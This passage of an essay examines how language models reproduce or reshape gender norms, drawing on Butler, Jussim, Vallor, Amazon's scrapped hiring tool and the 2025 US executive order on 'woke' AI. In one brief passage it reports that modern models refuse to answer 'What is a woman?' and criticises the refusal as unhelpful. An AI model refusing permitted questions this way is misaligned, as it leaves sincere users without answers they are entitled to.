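Butler's theory implies that a language model can strengthen gender norms even if it only copies its training data, because repetition is what keeps gender in place. Hafner and colleagues apply this idea to language, arguing that words make some genders easy to imagine, and that a language with ready terms for only some experiences can limit which ones people regard as normal or even possible. If this is right, a model that faithfully copies its training data helps preserve the gender norms in it.

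Vallor's account of a hiring tool at Amazon gives a simpler counterexample. Amazon wanted software that would choose engineers better than its recruiters did, and trained it on records of past applications and careers. The tool marked down applications that contained the word "women's", such as one from the president of a women's chess club, and Amazon scrapped it. The tool scored applications rather than writing stories, but if Amazon had relied on it, copying past decisions would have been enough to keep women out of new jobs, even without exaggerating the bias in those decisions.

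Fiction offers some evidence about how much repetition it takes to change a model's predictions. *Crossing the Gender Binary* used a model to compare science fiction with general fiction, and its predictions crossed from feminine to masculine at almost the same rate in both (17.2 and 16.8 percent). Even where a science fiction novel reversed its world's gender roles, the model still gave the masculine term a much higher probability. The paper concludes that the genre has not repeated such reversals often enough to change the model's predictions. Women who run cities are still rare in English prose as a whole. The finding applies only to the model, since readers may learn more quickly from one memorable novel.

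The best defence of the premise that copying cannot reinforce a norm is that generated text often replaces similar human text, in which case it changes nothing. This defence fails where people would otherwise have read nothing, or where human writers would have dropped the norm but generated text still repeats it. Copying can therefore reinforce a norm, though it would be wrong to assume that it always does.

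### Accurate stereotypes and individual people

Lee Jussim has spent years arguing against the view, once held by many psychologists, that stereotypes are false almost by definition. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (2015), Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein call stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. Researchers measure it in two ways. The first is how far people's estimates are from the true figures. Jussim counts an estimate within 10 percentage points as accurate and one within 20 as a near miss. The second is how strongly the estimates correlate with the true figures. In the survey by Kazemi and colleagues, Americans' beliefs about occupations correlated very strongly with the true figures.

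These standards allow a fair amount of exaggeration. The stories that amplify the gender difference in the hypothetical town are only 15 points off for each job, so they would count as near misses, and they still put the two jobs in the right order. Someone could therefore accept Jussim's evidence and still object to the stories.

In a 2017 commentary criticizing Jussim's work, Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "80 percent of nurses are women", from generic ones, such as "nurses are women". People accept generic statements on little evidence. Many agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although only a tiny share do. If most stereotypes are generic, estimating percentages well doesn't show that a person's stereotypes are accurate. A child who hears forty stories about nurses probably learns something closer to the generic belief than to a percentage.

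It's also hard to find a true figure to compare stereotypes about traits with. Researchers often use people's descriptions of themselves, but a man who has learned that men shouldn't be shy may describe himself as less shy than he is. Jussim can reply that this is also a problem for claims that stereotypes are inaccurate. That seems right, so the accuracy of many stereotypes about character remains unknown. A prescriptive norm such as "women ought to be gentle" has no percentage to match, so text that copies it accurately is accurate only about what people demand.

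Even a true average can be the wrong thing to apply to a person. Suppose a user mentions a nurse in the town and gives no other information. The odds that the nurse is a woman are 4 to 1, so "she" is the best guess. Then the user mentions the nurse's wife. If 2 percent of the female nurses and 60 percent of the male nurses have wives, the odds become

4 × (0.02 / 0.60) ≈ 0.13

and the probability that the nurse is a woman falls from 80 to about 12 percent. Jussim and colleagues defend the use of averages mainly for cases where people know little else, and argue that people do rely on individual facts when they have them. The calculation supports them on the logic. It also shows how little an average is worth once a user has supplied a relevant fact, or could supply one if the chatbot asked.

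The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about even when the evidence supports it, as when someone at a conference assumes the only female surgeon is a nurse. Others think only actions can wrong people. The dispute matters for references, rewritten emails and advice, which are about real people. A wrong guess can't harm an invented nurse, so for fiction, accuracy across a whole collection of stories is more relevant than accuracy about any single character.

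If a model advises a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man, its figure may correctly predict her next salary while helping to bring it about, so accuracy doesn't fully justify the advice.

A related objection is that a model has no way to distinguish patterns worth copying from those that aren't. A passage quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended* observes that "nurse" occurs near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because of how society happens to be arranged. Models learn both associations from the same distributions of words and, according to the passage, have no basis for distinguishing them. This may hold for pretraining, but finished models treat the two kinds of association differently. When Apsel and Jones turned on reasoning in Claude, its stereotyped associations weakened considerably, but its ordinary word associations did not.

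### The mirror as a metaphor

Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) compares AI models to mirrors but does not use the comparison to excuse what they produce. Vallor applies it only to models built from human speech, writing and decisions, which excludes AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A mirror's coating and glass determine how much light it returns and whether the image is distorted or magnified, and developers similarly choose what an algorithm will emphasise or leave out. Vallor therefore argues that no mirror or algorithm is neutral. In a passage quoted in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, Vallor warns that mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort" what is in front of them.

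The mirror metaphor is useful against the idea that there is someone behind the text, but less useful for predicting what the text will contain. In a speech published by New Humanist, Vallor says an AI mirror can reflect only the past, because it has no other data. Yet models have written stories in which women hold a far larger share of some jobs than they have ever held. Vallor could attribute this to the coating, and she says in the interview with Gordon that better design can make AI correct old biases. But if the mirror can show either the past or a deliberate departure from it, the metaphor is compatible with almost any result.

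Fadaei and colleagues prefer the phrase "cracked mirror", which they take from Hayles's book *Bacteria to AI* (2025). It suggests that a model returns a distorted version of the patterns in human language. The image fits their experiment, in which the three models differed too much for any one of them to represent the culture. But a crack is accidental, whereas developers change a model's behaviour on purpose. Hayles allows for such changes in her own essay, where she warns that models would act on the biases in human writing if developers left them without guardrails.

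A mirror is also a poor comparison because a model's text can become training data for the next model, whereas a reflection does not change the face.

In 2021, Bender and colleagues warned of "value-lock", in which software built on a language model keeps older and less inclusive views in circulation. Social movements change how people talk about groups, often by deliberately replacing old terms and stories, but a model keeps the language of its training text until someone retrains it, and the cost of training discourages frequent updates. The concern was reasonable at the time. Developers have since changed the gender patterns of their models substantially, sometimes within a single model's post-training, so models need not keep the patterns of their training text. The remaining worry is that some view will be fixed for as long as a model is in use, though it may be the developer's recent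 view rather than one the public held decades ago.

### Four aims for generated text

If neither society nor the training text determines what a model writes, developers have to choose what it should aim for. They could have it match the facts, so that 80 percent of the nurses in stories about the town are women. It is hard to see what else would be acceptable for factual questions, and medical students should see a realistic range of patients. Matching the facts also gives critics a public standard to check the model's output against.

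However, facts vary by place and year. In-Mind notes that models trained on mostly American data may default to American patterns for the whole world. The model also has to vary gender across thousands of conversations, and a reader who asks for one story never sees the pattern. Asking for realism did not help in the script experiment by Kazemi and colleagues.

A developer could instead match local beliefs. The best argument for this is respect for users, since a company in California has no special authority over how people in Lagos or Delhi imagine a secretary. Users may also prefer it. In-Mind describes a system for recommending college majors whose developers had removed the influence of gender. Users preferred the biased version and gave significantly lower ratings to suggestions that went against stereotypes. But people within a country disagree, and majority beliefs can be mistaken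 or harsh. In a community where most people think girls should marry before 18, matching local beliefs could mean advising a 16-year-old girl to marry.

Representing women and men equally requires no census or survey. It gives girls and boys the same number of characters of their own gender, and anyone can check it by counting. It works best for stories with no particular setting. It would mislead in a story about the crew of a warship in 1805, and Google's Gemini produced images of female popes when its developers pushed for diversity without regard to history. Equal numbers can also hide unequal roles, and a half-and-half rule does not settle how often nonbinary people should appear.

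Finally, a model can leave gender unstated. This is the best policy for rewriting a message about a real person whose gender the user didn't mention, because any guess may be wrong and "they" is usually available. It has greater drawbacks in fiction, because many readers will imagine a man by default and the story has no stated heroine. It is also much harder to follow in Spanish than in English.

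Excessive neutrality leaves questions unanswered. Hafner recalls that early models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones decline to answer. The refusal insults nobody, but it doesn't help a user who sincerely wants to know about the philosophical dispute.

Picking one of these aims for everything would be a mistake. A model should answer a question about the workforce with the facts, and when it polishes an email, it should leave the person's gender as the user gave it. Advice should depend on what the user wants. For fiction without a specified setting, equal numbers of male and female characters are a sensible starting point if the user can easily override them, though someone who wants stories to resemble the world could reasonably disagree.

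### Developers' values and the American order

That disagreement leads to the objection that developers who correct a model replace habits that came from millions of writers with the preferences of a few companies, usually without telling users what they changed. The political leanings of current models give the objection some support. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), summarises a Washington Post analysis of models' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent, and never gave a right-leaning view alone. These answers were about politics, not characters in stories, and they don't show how much of the lean came from deliberate choices and how much from the training text.

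However, leaving a model uncorrected is also a choice, because developers must decide which text to train on, how to sample from the model and which answers to reward. The objection therefore supports openness and user control more strongly than it supports forgoing correction.

The US government has taken up the objection in its rules for buying AI. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the output unless the user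 asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump's 2025 executive order on "woke" AI defines DEI to include the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which directly concerns who appears in generated text. The definition also covers the incorporation of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "transgenderism". The order's main example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. In Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, presents it as a contractual standard of accuracy and truthfulness.

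That case is strong for images of real historical figures. It is weaker for a story about an invented engineer, because there are no facts about her to get wrong and the truth-seeking principle covers only requests for facts or analysis. The neutrality principle is broader, but it forbids only intentional judgements. It would apparently allow a male default that a model picked up in pretraining, but might forbid a developer's attempt to correct it. This treats uncorrected text as neutral, which is reasonable only if such text gives a fairly accurate picture of society. One practical argument for the distinction is that officials can read a developer's instructions, but nobody can list every pattern a model has learned by accident. The order also lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions and evaluations, so a developer who openly aimed for equal numbers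 of men and women might satisfy it.

The executive order applies only to federal purchasing, and according to its text, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must document their training and their scores on tests of accuracy and bias, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

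The order remains in force in late 2026, but some contract language has become milder. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, adopted a clause for AI contracts that took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and may suspend their use at any time.

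Nobody has defined that phrase clearly enough to settle whether a surplus of female engineers would count. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says she doesn't know exactly what it means and that it could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides templates for enforcing the principles in contracts.

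Developers' published policies are less specific than either side of this dispute might expect. In-Mind suggests that companies such as OpenAI seem to want AI to drive social change, and cites OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024). That study tests only whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names, and reports that fewer than 1 percent of the differences between names reflected a harmful stereotype. A model could treat users named Kelly and Joseph identically and still make every engineer a man in the stories it writes for them.

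OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to assume an objective point of view by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for even-handedness and for neutral rather than politically loaded terms. Neither rule determines whether the engineer in a bedtime story should be a woman or a man, so a parent with a preference still needs to state it in the prompt.
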